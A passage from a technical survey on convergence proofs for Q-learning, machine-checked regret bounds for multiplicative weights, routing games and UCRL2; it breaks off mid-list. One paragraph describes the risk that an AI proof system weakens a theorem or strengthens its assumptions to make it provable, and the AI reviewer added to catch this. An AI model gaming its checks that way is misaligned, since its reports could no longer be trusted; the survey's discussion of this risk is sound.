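The learner keeps a table with one entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action. The entry estimates the discounted reward that follows if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible from then on. After each action, the learner observes the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and changes one entry:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)-Q(s,a)\right]$$

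The step size $\alpha$ determines how far the entry moves towards its target, $r+\gamma\max_b Q(s',b)$. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the entry is 5, the reward is 1 and the best entry for the next state is 10. The target is then 10, and a step size of 0.1 moves the entry to 5.5.

The target uses the best next action even if the learner takes a different one, so a learner that acts at random can still estimate the values of the best policy.

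### Why the estimates should converge

Each target depends on other entries, which are also wrong at first, so it isn't obvious that the table improves. The argument starts with what the targets would be on average. The *Bellman operator* $\mathcal{T}$ replaces every entry by its average target:

$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_b Q(s',b)$$

The table of correct values, $Q^*$, is the only one that this operation leaves unchanged. The operator is also a *contraction*, which means that it brings any table closer to $Q^*$:

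$$\max_{s,a}|(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)|\;\le\;\gamma\max_{s,a}|Q(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)|$$

If every entry is within 8 of its correct value, the best entry for any next state is within 8 of the correct best value. With a discount factor of 0.9, the average targets are then within 7.2 of the correct values. After 22 applications of the operator, the largest error is less than a tenth of its original size.

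The learner can't apply the operator because it has no access to the probabilities $P$. It gets only one next state at a time, so its target is correct on average but noisy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Q-learning update as a moving average of these noisy targets. The update is a form of *stochastic approximation*, which approaches an unknown value through many small corrections based on noisy data.

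The step sizes must shrink, or the noise would keep moving the estimates. The usual requirements, the *Robbins-Monro conditions*, are

$$\sum_t\alpha_t=\infty,\qquad\sum_t\alpha_t^2<\infty$$

The first condition lets the estimates move any distance. Step sizes of $1/t^2$ violate it because they add up to only about 1.64, so the estimates may stop short of the target. The second condition limits the accumulated effect of the noise, and a constant step size violates it. Step sizes of $1/t$ satisfy both.

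The textbook theorem, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it, also assumes that rewards are bounded and that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. The table then converges to $Q^*$ with probability one.

### Earlier machine-checked proofs

Nathan Fulton, who developed the shielded cruise control with Platzer, also worked on machine-checked proofs that learning algorithms find the best policy. In *CertRL* (2020), Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues used Coq (now Rocq) to verify *value iteration*, which applies the Bellman operator repeatedly until the values barely change, and *policy iteration*, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

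One of their examples is a turtle that collects stars and avoids red squares on a 25-square grid. With probability 1/4, it moves opposite to the direction it chose. They proved in Coq that this grid is a Markov decision process, so all their theorems apply to it. But value iteration requires the exact transition probabilities, so although the turtle's movements are random, the computation contains no noise and nothing has to be learned from experience.

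Vajjha, Shinnar and Pestun (2022), in *Formalization of a Stochastic Approximation Theorem*, added the noise. With Trager, they verified a general theorem that Dvoretzky had proved in the 1950s. It concerns a sequence of estimates in which each new estimate is a function $T_n$ of the earlier ones plus noise $W_n$:

$$x_{n+1}=T_n(x_1,\ldots,x_n)+W_n$$

The noise must be zero on average, whatever has happened so far, and its total variance must be finite. Without the noise, each step must bring the estimate closer to a fixed point $x^*$, apart from small exceptions:

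$$|T_n(x_1,\ldots,x_n)-x^*|\le\max\big(a_n,\;(1+b_n)|x_n-x^*|-c_n\big)$$

Here $a_n$ approaches zero, the sum of the $b_n$ is finite and the sum of the $c_n$ is infinite. The estimates then converge to $x^*$ with probability one.

Vajjha and colleagues chose this theorem partly because it implies that Q-learning converges, but they did not go on to prove that convergence. Their Coq version also covers only single numbers, not tables. Chevallier later verified Dvoretzky's theorem in Isabelle and thought that a proof for Q-learning was close. Zhang disagrees. In early versions of Q-learning, each entry had its own step size, which depended on how often the learner had updated that entry. Modern versions use one step size for the whole table, and it shrinks even while the learner is updating other entries. A convergence proof must therefore show that each entry still receives enough updates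 before the steps become too small. This is true under moderate assumptions, but Zhang considers it far from easy to formalise.

### What Zhang proved

The theorem for Q-learning is as follows. Fix a policy $\pi$, and suppose that the sequence of state-action pairs it produces is an irreducible and aperiodic Markov chain. Let the step sizes be

$$\alpha_t=\frac{1}{(t+2)^{\nu}},\qquad \tfrac23<\nu<1$$

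Then

$$\Pr\left(\lim_{t\to\infty}Q_t=Q^*\right)=1$$

This rests on several assumptions:

- The environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, and rewards that depend only on the state and the action.
- The policy that collects the data never changes.
- *Irreducible* means that the learner can eventually get from any state-action pair to any other. A car that can crash beyond repair violates this, because no action leads out of the wreck.
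- *Aperiodic* means that visits don't follow a fixed rhythm. A robot that strictly alternates between two rooms violates this.

Under the second assumption, the learner never uses the table to choose an action, so its behaviour doesn't improve as the table does. If it starts by acting at random, it will still be acting at random after a billion steps. Someone has to stop the run and switch to the policy that picks the action with the highest entry in each state. The theorem alone doesn't determine when to do so, because the table is never exactly correct at a finite time.

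Zhang also proved convergence for any step sizes that satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions, provided the samples are independent. A program can draw such samples from a simulator, but a robot moving through a building can't, because each of its positions depends on the one before.

### The route through the Robbins-Siegmund theorem

Most published proofs compare the learning process with a differential equation. Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, contains little about differential equations, so Zhang took a different route:

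1. Split each update into its long-run average and noise. On average, an entry moves towards its Bellman target in proportion to how often the learner visits it. This averaged update is still a contraction towards $Q^*$, though a weaker one.
2. Choose a Lyapunov function that measures the distance to $Q^*$. The largest error in the table is the natural measure, but it isn't smooth, and the proof needs smoothness. Zhang uses $V(Q)=\frac12\|Q-Q^*\|_p^2$, where $\|x\|_p=(\sum_i|x_i|^p)^{1/p}$. For large $p$, this norm is close to the largest error.
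3. Show that $V$ shrinks on average, apart from a small error term.
4. Apply the Robbins-Siegmund theorem, which then implies that $V$ converges to zero.

The power $p$ can be large. If the averaged update multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma'$, the proof requires $\gamma'(|S||A|)^{1/p}<1$, where $|S||A|$ is the number of entries in the table. For example, if there are 10 states and two actions, the discount factor is 0.9, and the learner visits all 20 state-action pairs equally often, then $\gamma'=1-0.1/20=0.995$ and $p$ must be at least about 600. The size of $p$ doesn't affect the learner, because $V$ is used only in the proof.

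The version of the Robbins-Siegmund theorem that Zhang formalised concerns nonnegative random quantities $V_n$ that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{n+1}\mid\text{past}]\le(1-\beta_n)V_n+C\beta_n^2$$

where the $\beta_n$ satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions. Without the last term, $V_n$ would be a supermartingale, like the certificates for random systems. The last term allows noise to push it up a little, but the total of these pushes is finite, whereas the downward pull never runs out. $V_n$ therefore converges to zero with probability one.

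Step 3 is harder when successive samples depend on each other. For example, a robot in the east wing of a building will probably still be there at the next step, so its data are temporarily unrepresentative and the noise isn't zero on average. Zhang groups the updates into blocks that get longer as the step sizes shrink. Over a long block, the robot's starting point matters little, and the remaining bias is small enough to include in the error term. This argument works only if $\nu > 2/3$. Zhang calls this restriction an artefact of the method, and a proof on paper already exists for $\nu=1$.

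The most laborious part was proving that the average update several steps ahead is the sum of the updates at each possible future state, weighted by that state's probability. People consider this obvious, but the proof took about 1,000 lines of Lean, a tenth of the project, because Lean defines such averages very abstractly.

### Errors in published convergence proofs

That much detail may seem excessive, but Zhang lists several published convergence proofs that turned out to be wrong or incomplete.

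Degris, White and Sutton (2012) announced a convergence proof in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic* for an algorithm that improves one policy using data from another. They later added a correction that describes two mistakes. First, their update direction isn't the gradient of any function, so the stable points the algorithm was supposed to converge to may not exist. Second, they had assumed that an update which improves the policy on average over the states in the data also improves it over the states the new policy visits. Zhang describes one major result in the accepted version as "entirely wrong". According to the correction, the results still hold if the policy has separate parameters for each state, but not necessarily if states share parameters.

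In *Learning and Planning in Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Wan, Naik and Sutton (2020) examined a 2016 proof for an algorithm that maximises average reward. One lemma treats the value of the state the learner reaches as equal to the average over all the states it could have reached. If an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, the average is 5, but the learner never reaches a state worth 5. The proof works only if nothing in the environment is random, which the 2016 paper did not state. Wan and colleagues proved convergence for their own algorithm.

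Lean would not have accepted the lemma without the missing assumption or a different proof. Missing assumptions also spread when people restate a theorem. Aidan Yang's *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos* examines a reinforcement learning result that neuroscientists often cite. They usually state it without its boundedness assumption, and Lean-checked counterexamples show that this version is false.

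People notice some errors only when a program tries to reproduce the proof. *ProofLoom* (Wang, Li and Yuan, 2026) reports 28 discrepancies in published work on optimisation, affecting 22 of the 33 algorithms it formalised. One concerns sharpness-aware minimisation, a method for training neural networks. The method's theorem assumes that random changes of a certain size to the network's weights don't reduce the average loss, but the proof applies this assumption to smaller changes. In the paper's counterexample, the loss is 0.4 without any change, 0.473 with the larger changes and 0.382 with the smaller ones.

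Lean can't detect when a correct theorem differs from what its author meant. Zhang notes that there is no general way to check automatically whether a formal statement captures the informal one, so human experts still have to read it.

### How long convergence takes

The smallest possible example has one state, one action and a reward of 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the correct value is $1/(1-0.99)=100$. The example contains no noise, and each update multiplies the error by

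$$1-0.01\,\alpha_t$$

With a step size of 1, the error would halve after 69 updates. A learner in a noisy environment has to use shrinking steps, and how quickly the error falls then depends heavily on the schedule. All four schedules below satisfy the Robbins-Monro conditions.

| Step size at update $t$ | Updates to halve the error | Updates to reduce it to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| $1/t$ | about $2^{100}$, or $10^{30}$ | about $10^{200}$ |
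| $t^{-0.8}$ | about 700,000 | about 7 billion |
| $t^{-0.7}$ | about 28,000 | about 14 million |
| $1/(1+0.01t)$ | 100 | 9,900 |

A learner that starts at 0 and uses steps of $1/t$ has an estimate of about 13 after a million updates. The convergence theorem applies to this learner, but in practice its estimate will never get near 100. The last schedule works much better because it takes the discount factor into account, keeping the steps large for about the first hundred updates, the timescale on which the error can shrink.

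A poor estimate doesn't always lead to a poor decision. The learner in this example has only one action, so its policy is optimal from the start. If two actions are worth 100 and 90, the learner prefers the better one as soon as both estimates are within 5 of their true values. But with the schedule $1/t$, reaching even that accuracy could take impractically long.

Finite-time bounds deal with this problem. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a simulator provides a new sample for every state-action pair in each round. With well-chosen step sizes, Q-learning then brings every entry within $\varepsilon$ of its correct value with high probability after a number of samples of order

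$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10 states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.99 and an error of 1, this is about 2 billion samples, if the unknown constant is 1. Methods that first estimate the transition probabilities and then plan need only $(1-\gamma)^3$ in the denominator, which gives 20 million. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) also notes that Q-learning handles long horizons less efficiently than such methods. When the data come from a single run, the number of samples also depends on how often the learner visits the rarest pair.

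*Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (Wang, Xu and Chi, 2026) proves a bound on regret for a variant of Q-learning that explores by adding randomness to its estimates. If the best action is always better than the others by some margin, the bound grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of episodes. But it is also proportional to the sixth power of an episode's length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

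Zhang's Lean proof contains no rates. Zhang expects that several kinds of rate would be straightforward to add.

### Neural networks, replay and changing policies

A table is impractical if the state is a camera image, because there are too many possible images. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, so an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. It usually adds *experience replay*, in which the learner stores past transitions and trains on random samples of them. The learner also chooses most of its actions using its current estimates, so its policy changes as it learns.

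Zhang's theorem covers none of these. A changing policy is particularly difficult because the estimates then influence which data arrive next, and Zhang expects the framework would need major changes to handle this. *TorchLean* (2026) brings neural networks and reinforcement learning into Lean. It includes Bellman operators and a small grid world, but Lean does not reason about its replay memory or optimiser.

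Neural networks are not even necessary for convergence to fail. In 1995, Baird published a counterexample in which the estimates are simple weighted sums. Its usual textbook version has six outer states and one central state. All rewards are zero, so every correct value is zero. The learner evaluates the policy that always moves to the centre. It has eight adjustable weights, and its estimates are

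$$\hat V(\text{outer state } i)=2w_i+w_8,\qquad \hat V(\text{centre})=w_7+2w_8$$

If all the weights were zero, every estimate would be correct. Suppose instead that $w_7$ starts at 10 and the others at 1, so the estimates are 3 for the outer states and 12 for the centre. The discount factor is 0.99, and the learner updates all seven states equally often with a step size of 0.01.

The target for each outer state is $0.99\times12=11.88$, so the updates raise $w_i$ and the shared weight $w_8$. But $w_8$ counts twice in the estimate for the centre, so this estimate rises too. The centre's own target is 99% of its current estimate, so its own update lowers the estimate only slightly. After one round of updates, the outer estimates are 3.89 and the central one is 13.06. After 1,000 rounds, the central estimate exceeds a billion. This calculation has no noise, and a smaller step size only delays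 the growth.

The cause is a mismatch between the data and the policy. The policy under evaluation would reach the centre after one step and stay there, but the learner keeps updating the outer states as often as the centre. Weighted-sum estimates like these converge if the learner updates each state as often as the policy visits it and the features aren't redundant. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved this in 1997, and Zhang has verified it in Lean for finite environments. The result doesn't cover Q-learning, which evaluates the best policy with data from another one.

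Researchers have since proved convergence in some of the remaining cases:

- *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* gives conditions under which Q-learning with weighted sums converges. The policy that collects the data must be fixed and must try every action. A further condition in effect requires it to be similar to the policy that the learner is evaluating.
- Gradient temporal-difference methods change the update so that it converges even with data from another policy. Zhang thinks the basic versions would be straightforward to formalise.
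- Liu, Xie and Zhang proved in 2025 that Q-learning with weighted sums and a suitable changing policy approaches a bounded set. The estimates then don't grow forever as in Baird's example, but they may not settle on a single answer.

For neural networks, most available proofs cover modified algorithms or require restrictive conditions. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026) still refers to a "wealth of open problems" in the theory of Q-learning.

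### Proofs written by AI

Zhang started with no knowledge of Lean and finished the project part-time in three months. Zhang used language models to explain Lean, search Mathlib and prove some small lemmas, but judged in November 2025 that they could not have done the project alone or with little help. The models often made things up, and they could not reliably translate theorems into formal statements or design a framework that others could extend. Gauss, an AI agent, had formalised a strong version of the prime number theorem, but it relied on an 83-page plan written by people.

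This judgement was soon out of date. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Gauss later formalised the proofs of the densest way to pack spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, in about 200,000 lines of Lean. It again started from a human plan for 8 dimensions, but worked from the original paper for 24.

In learning theory, Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026) formalised much of the theory of how well conclusions from a sample carry over to new data. In their paper, *AI4SLT*, people designed the proof strategies and AI agents wrote the proofs. *From Agents to Axioms* describes a library of 412 theorems and lemmas in the same field. Its maintainers trust a machine-written change only after Lean accepts it and an automatic check shows which axioms it uses. The system in *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) also checks the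 convergence theory of an optimisation method, in 7,384 lines of Lean.

ProofLoom comes closest to what Zhang thought impossible. Given a published algorithm, a theorem and its proof, it writes the definitions, the formal statement and the complete Lean proof without human help. Its 33 formalisations total about 490,000 lines and have no gaps. They concern stochastic optimisation rather than reinforcement learning, but the difficulties overlap. For example, one proof required the system to derive the average of a noise term from everything that had happened before, the kind of step that took Zhang 1,000 lines. On 15 test tasks, each with a 48-hour limit, human raters gave the results an average of 6.3 out of 7 for textbook algorithms and 6.4 for research papers.

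The main remaining risk is that such a system proves the wrong theorem. When a proof gets stuck, ProofLoom may revise its formal model of the algorithm, and an easy way to make a theorem provable is to strengthen its assumptions or weaken its conclusion. A separate AI reviewer therefore compares each revision with the original paper. In a test on 43 obstacles, the system proposed one incorrect repair with the reviewer and six without it. Wang, Li and Yuan acknowledge that the reviewer is also a language model, and that repeated errors could gradually make a theorem differ from the one in the original paper.

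## Verified regret bounds for multiplicative weights

Zhang's theorem about Q-learning gives no convergence rate, and it assumes an environment whose probabilities never change. *Multiplicative weights* is a simpler learning algorithm with a stronger kind of guarantee, a bound on its regret after any number of rounds that requires almost no assumptions about the environment. *Verified Learning Without Regret* (Merten, Bagnall and Stewart, 2018) proves this bound in Coq for an executable program, then uses it to bound the total cost of a system in which several such learners interact.

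### Two rounds by hand

The learner chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of actions $A$ and tries to keep its costs low. It works as follows:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. Pick an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
3. Observe what every action cost in this round, including those not chosen. Each cost $c_t(a)$ lies between −1 and 1.
4. Multiply the weight of each action by $1-\eta\,c_t(a)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ is at most 1/2. Return to step 2.

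Here are two rounds for a driver with two routes and a learning rate of 0.5:

| Round | Weights of A and B | Probabilities | Costs | Driver's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.7 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.95 and 0.65 | 0.594 and 0.406 | 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.24 |

The driver's expected total is 0.64. Taking route A both times would have given a total of 0.3, so the regret is 0.34, or 0.17 per round. The weights are now 0.855 and 0.5525, so the driver will take route A about 61% of the time.

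The random choice is essential because an opponent who could predict the driver's route could assign that route a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0 in every round. The driver would then lose 1 each round, although one of the two routes would have had an average loss of at most 0.5.

### Why regret stays small

The proof follows the sum of the weights, $\Gamma_t$. Let $L$ be the learner's total expected cost over $T$ rounds and $L^*$ the total cost of the best fixed action. If the learner's expected cost in a round is $\bar c_t$, the update multiplies the sum by exactly $1-\eta\bar c_t$. In the example, the sum falls from 2 to 1.6 and then to 1.4075. Since $1-x\le e^{-x}$,

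$$\Gamma_{T+1}\le |A|\,e^{-\eta L}$$

The sum is also at least as large as the final weight of the best action. Because $\ln(1-x)\ge -x-x^2$ for $x$ between −1/2 and 1/2,

$$\Gamma_{T+1}\ge e^{-\eta L^*-\eta^2T}$$

So if the learner pays a lot, the sum shrinks quickly, but it can't fall below the weight of the best action. Combining the two inequalities, taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta T$ gives the bound on average regret:

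$$\frac{L-L^*}{T}\le\eta+\frac{\ln|A|}{\eta T}$$

The learning rate $\sqrt{\ln|A|/T}$ minimises the bound, which is then $2\sqrt{\ln|A|/T}$. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, this rate is about 0.015 and the average regret is at most about 0.03 per round. With 1,000 actions the bound rises only to 0.053, but halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

The designer has to choose the learning rate for a planned number of rounds. With ten actions and a rate of 0.015, the bound after 100 rounds is about 1.5, which excludes very little because average regret can't exceed 2. Running the learner far beyond 10,000 rounds brings the bound closer to 0.015 but never below it.

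The theorem requires only that costs stay within the stated range and that the learner sees all of them. The costs needn't follow a Markov decision process or any fixed probabilities, and they may be set by an opponent who knows the algorithm and its current weights but not the random draw for the coming round. The theorem limits the expected cost, so the actual average can differ by chance, typically by no more than about 0.01 over 10,000 rounds.

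*Hedge* is a version of multiplicative weights that multiplies each weight by $e^{-\eta c}$. *On the Universal Near Optimality of Hedge* (2025) studies it for actions that consist of $d$ yes-or-no choices, such as a path that uses or avoids each of $d$ links. For any set of permitted actions, no algorithm can improve on Hedge's bound by more than a factor of order $\sqrt{\log d}$.

However, regret compares the driver only with the best single route. Suppose route A has a loss of 0 on odd days and 1 on even days, and route B has the reverse. Each route then has an average loss of 0.5, so a driver who also averages 0.5 has no regret, even though taking A on odd days and B on even days would have given a loss of 0.

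### From the theorem to a running program

A program can contain bugs even if the theorem about its algorithm is correct. Merten and colleagues therefore connected the two in Coq through three layers:

- The top layer is a mathematical description of the algorithm, close to the four steps above. They proved the regret bound for this layer.
- The middle layer is a small programming language with commands for updating weights, sending out probabilities and receiving costs. Formal rules define what each command does.
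- The bottom layer is an interpreter that executes programs in this language and stores the weights in an efficient data structure.

Each layer provably behaves only in ways that the layer above allows, so the regret bound also holds for the interpreter. Using a different proof of the bound only requires changing the top layer.

The interpreter computes with exact fractions whose denominators are powers of two, so it avoids the rounding errors that Reluplex had. Bagnall, Merten and Stewart (2017) explain in *Brief Announcement* that they verified the update $1-\eta c$ for this reason, rather than Hedge's exponential, which has no exact representation as a fraction. The best learning rate is usually irrational too, but Merten and colleagues proved that a nearby value is almost as good. A rate that is 10% too high raises the bound by less than half a percent. However, exact fractions get longer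 in every round. If the learning rate and the costs have ten binary places each, a weight can have 200,000 binary places after 10,000 rounds.

Stewart (2017), in *Certified Multiplicative Weights Update*, puts the size of the development at 7,862 lines, somewhat less than Zhang's proof for Q-learning.

Coq translates the interpreter into OCaml. Users have to trust this translation and the unverified OCaml code that carries messages between the learners. In the formal model, a central server waits until every learner has sent its probabilities, and no message gets lost. The theorem about the whole system covers only runs that every learner has completed, so it doesn't apply if one learner crashes and the server waits forever. Merten and colleagues suggest combining their work with Verdi, a Coq framework for building programs that tolerate lost and duplicated messages.

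### From one learner to a whole system

Their main application is a network in which $N$ players each choose a path for their traffic. The delay on a path depends on how many others use it, and the others are learning too. The regret bound applies here because it holds for any sequence of costs, including one that other learners produce. Zhang's theorem about Q-learning wouldn't apply, because the environment changes whenever another learner changes its behaviour. In terms of the assume-guarantee rule, each learner's guarantee needs almost no assumption about the rest of the system.

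Low regret for every player doesn't ensure a low total cost, since all of them may be making the best of a traffic jam that they cause together. The proof also needs a property of the game that Tim Roughgarden introduced, called *smoothness*. Let $s$ be a list of everyone's choices, $C_i(s)$ the cost to player $i$ and $C(s)$ the total cost. A game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if the following inequality is true whichever two lists $s$ and $s^*$ one compares:

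$$\sum_i C_i(s^*_i,s_{-i})\le\mu\,C(s)+\lambda\,C(s^*)$$

The left side sums the cost each player would incur if that player alone switched from its choice in $s$ to its choice in $s^*$.

Now let $s^*$ be the choices with the lowest total cost, and let $s$ be the choices in a randomly selected round of the learners' play. If each player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, none of them could have saved more than $\varepsilon$ per round by always playing its part of $s^*$:

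$$\mathbb{E}[C(s)]\le\sum_i\mathbb{E}[C_i(s^*_i,s_{-i})]+N\varepsilon$$

Smoothness limits the sum on the right:

$$\mathbb{E}[C(s)]\le\lambda\,C(s^*)+\mu\,\mathbb{E}[C(s)]+N\varepsilon$$

If $\mu$ is less than 1, moving the middle term to the left gives

$$\mathbb{E}[C(s)]\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\,C(s^*)+\frac{N\varepsilon}{1-\mu}$$

The factor $\lambda/(1-\mu)$ bounds the *price of anarchy*, the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost.

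For routing with linear delays, $\lambda=5/3$ and $\mu=1/3$, so the factor is 5/2. To see where these values come from, take a single link whose delay equals its number of users. Let $y$ players use it in $s^*$ and $z$ in $s$. The total delay on the link is then $y^2$ or $z^2$, and each of the $y$ players would pay at most $z+1$ after switching alone. Smoothness follows from the inequality

$$y(z+1)\le\tfrac53y^2+\tfrac13z^2$$

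which is true for all whole numbers that aren't negative. It can fail for fractions, such as $y=1$ and $z=1.5$, so traffic has to come in whole units.

Merten and colleagues proved in Coq that the game remains smooth when a designer scales the delays, adds a nonnegative constant, combines links or restricts the players to valid paths. An engineer who builds a network model from these operations needs no new proof of the 5/2 bound. The bound also holds for load balancing, where each stream of data is a player that chooses a server.

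In their numerical example, five players have 1,000 possible actions each. After fewer than 20,000 rounds, $\varepsilon$ falls to 0.0375 and the extra term is 0.28. The proof requires costs between 0 and 1, so the total can't exceed 5. The bound is therefore vacuous if the lowest possible total is above about 1.9, or 38% of the maximum.

Stewart also describes an experiment in which five players chose routes over links with delays of $x$, $10x+10$ and $10x+10$, where $x$ is the traffic on the link. Over ten trials of 50 rounds, the program roughly halved the cost. Stewart gives a value of 0.1325 for a symbol that stands for the learning rate in some places and the regret bound in others. Here it must be the learning rate, because after 50 rounds the theorem can't guarantee regret below 0.23 even with two routes. With three routes and this learning rate, the guaranteed regret is 0.30 and the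 extra term is 2.2, nearly half of the maximum total, so the theorem doesn't predict the halving.

### When every driver changes route at once

The theorem limits the average cost over a whole run, but the traffic may never settle into a fixed pattern. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, studied very large populations of drivers choosing between two routes by multiplicative weights. In their model every equilibrium is optimal, so the price of anarchy is 1. They proved that the traffic nevertheless becomes unstable once demand exceeds a threshold, because drivers leave the crowded route together and overload the other. If the two routes are equally good, the traffic ends up swinging between them. Otherwise it becomes chaotic at high enough demand.

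For example, suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two routes, and the delay on each route equals the number of drivers on it. After each round, every driver multiplies each route's weight by 0.99 for every unit of delay on that route. If 60% of the drivers start on the first route, its share in the next four rounds is 17%, 99%, 1% and 99%. The average delay is then close to 1,000, although an even split would give 500. With fewer than about 400 drivers, the traffic would settle at an even split.

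This doesn't contradict the verified theorem, which requires costs of at most 1. To use it, a designer has to divide the delays by 1,000, which makes the drivers react a thousand times more weakly. The theorem then guarantees an average regret of 0.02, or 20 units of delay, only after about 7,000 rounds, or 19 years of daily commutes. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) argue that convergence guarantees for congested networks in general have the same problem, because they depend on learning rates so small that the players hardly respond to the delays they experience.

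Smoothness can also fail. Merten and colleagues mention that games in which players build a network together aren't always smooth. Piliouras and colleagues give an example much closer to load balancing. A machine takes one second for its first task and two seconds for each further task, because it has to be set up again between tasks. The delay for $x$ tasks is $2x-1$, which is positive and increasing but has a negative constant term. Suppose one player uses the machine in $s^*$ and a different one uses it in $s$. If only the first player switched from $s$ to $s^*$, the machine would have two users and that player's delay would be 3, whereas the smoothness inequality for 5/3 and 1/3 allows only 2. Piliouras and colleagues proved that if constant terms may be negative, the price of anarchy has no upper limit, even with two players and positive, increasing delays.

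### When the environment reacts to the learner

Regret compares the learner with a fixed action on the losses that occurred. This comparison makes sense for predicting the weather, which doesn't depend on what the learner does. If the environment reacts to the learner, a different action would also have led to different losses later.

A learner can achieve low regret by provoking the environment into making all actions equally bad. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives a simple example. If the learner starts with a certain action, every action has a loss of 1 in all later rounds. If it starts with any other action, every action has a loss of 0 from then on. A learner that makes the wrong first choice incurs a loss of 1 in every later round but has zero regret, because no other action would have had a lower loss in any of those rounds.

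They therefore propose *policy regret*, which compares the learner's total cost with what it would have paid if it had played one action from the start and the environment had reacted to that:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t(a_1,\ldots,a_t)\right]-\min_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t(a,\ldots,a)$$

Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that when the loss in each round depends on all the actions so far, no algorithm can keep average policy regret small in every environment, because its first action may already be an irreversible mistake.

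A guarantee is possible if the environment's reaction depends only on the last $m$ actions. The learner then repeats each action for a block of more than $m$ rounds and learns only from the block's average loss. Early rounds in a block may still reflect the previous action, but the rest reflect only the current one. This works with algorithms that see only the loss of the action they chose, such as EXP3, a relative of multiplicative weights. With ten actions, losses between 0 and 1 and $m=1$, the resulting bound on EXP3's average policy regret is about 0.48 after 10,000 rounds and 0.10 after a million. The corresponding bounds on ordinary regret are 0.13 and 0.013.

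Low regret can even be harmful. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, describe an environment where the reward depends on the learner's previous two actions. If they were the same, the learner gets 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching. If they were different, it gets 0 whatever it does. Playing one action forever earns 1/2 per round, and no strategy does better in the long run. But this strategy has an average regret of 1/2, because switching would have paid 1 in each round. They prove that any learner with low regret in this environment earns almost nothing.

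The conflict disappears in a two-player game if both players use a stable algorithm with low regret. An algorithm is stable if changing a few recent rounds has little effect on its choices, as is true of multiplicative weights. Low regret then implies low policy regret, provided that the comparison covers the opponent's reactions to only a limited number of recent actions. A program that plays against people or unknown software can't rely on this result, because they may not use such an algorithm.

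### Later machine-checked proofs

Researchers have since verified regret bounds for several other online learners. Irving (2025), in *Regret bound for online gradient descent*, reports a Lean proof for decisions that vary continuously, such as how much water to release from a dam. The learner moves its decision a little in the direction that would have reduced the last cost. If the cost functions are convex with slope at most $G$, and any two permitted decisions are at most $D$ apart, regret is at most $\tfrac32GD\sqrt T$. As with multiplicative weights, the bound holds even if an opponent chooses the costs. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026) includes Lean proofs for online gradient descent and for Hedge with a fixed learning rate, but does not verify its results about probability in Lean.

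A driver usually learns the delay only on the route taken. Merten and colleagues left this case, called the *bandit* setting, for future work. Degenne and Rauber verified regret bounds for two bandit algorithms in *Bandit algorithms in Lean*. One tries every action a fixed number of times and then sticks with the one that did best. The other, UCB, favours actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried. Faber (2025) verified UCB in Isabelle in *Discrete Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm in HOL*. The standard theory of these algorithms assumes that each action's rewards come from a probability distribution that never changes, so it doesn't cover playing against an opponent or sharing a road with other learners.

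*Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents based on language models. These agents keep a record of earlier tasks and write reusable instructions for themselves, while the model's weights stay frozen. The paper uses a form of policy regret that compares the agent with complete alternative procedures, each of which produces its own history. Lean checked all thirteen numbered results. However, the bound in the main theorem includes seven allowances, among them one for useful instructions that the agent never wrote and one for differences between the agent and the algorithm in the proof. The theorem guarantees vanishing average regret only if these allowances and several other terms grow more slowly than the number of tasks. Li, Xu and colleagues verified one example in which these conditions hold, but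 the conditions must be established separately for any other agent.

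## Regret bounds, irreversible mistakes and wrong rewards

The regret bound for multiplicative weights does not account for how the learner's actions affect later losses. In *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) proved a bound that accounts for such effects. It applies to UCRL2, an algorithm that is not given the rewards or transition probabilities of its Markov decision process in advance. They compare the learner's total reward with what the best policy would get on its own path through the environment, so any reward the learner misses by getting into a bad position counts as regret.

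The theorem assumes that the learner can recover from every mistake. It also measures regret in the reward the learner receives, which may not reflect what people wanted.

### Optimism under uncertainty

UCRL2 keeps a record of every action it has tried in every state, and works as follows:

1. Estimate the average reward and the transition probabilities for each state-action pair. Give each estimate a margin of error, which shrinks as data accumulate.
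2. Consider all the decision processes that lie within these margins. With high probability, the true one is among them.
3. Pick the process in which the highest average reward is achievable, and compute its best policy.
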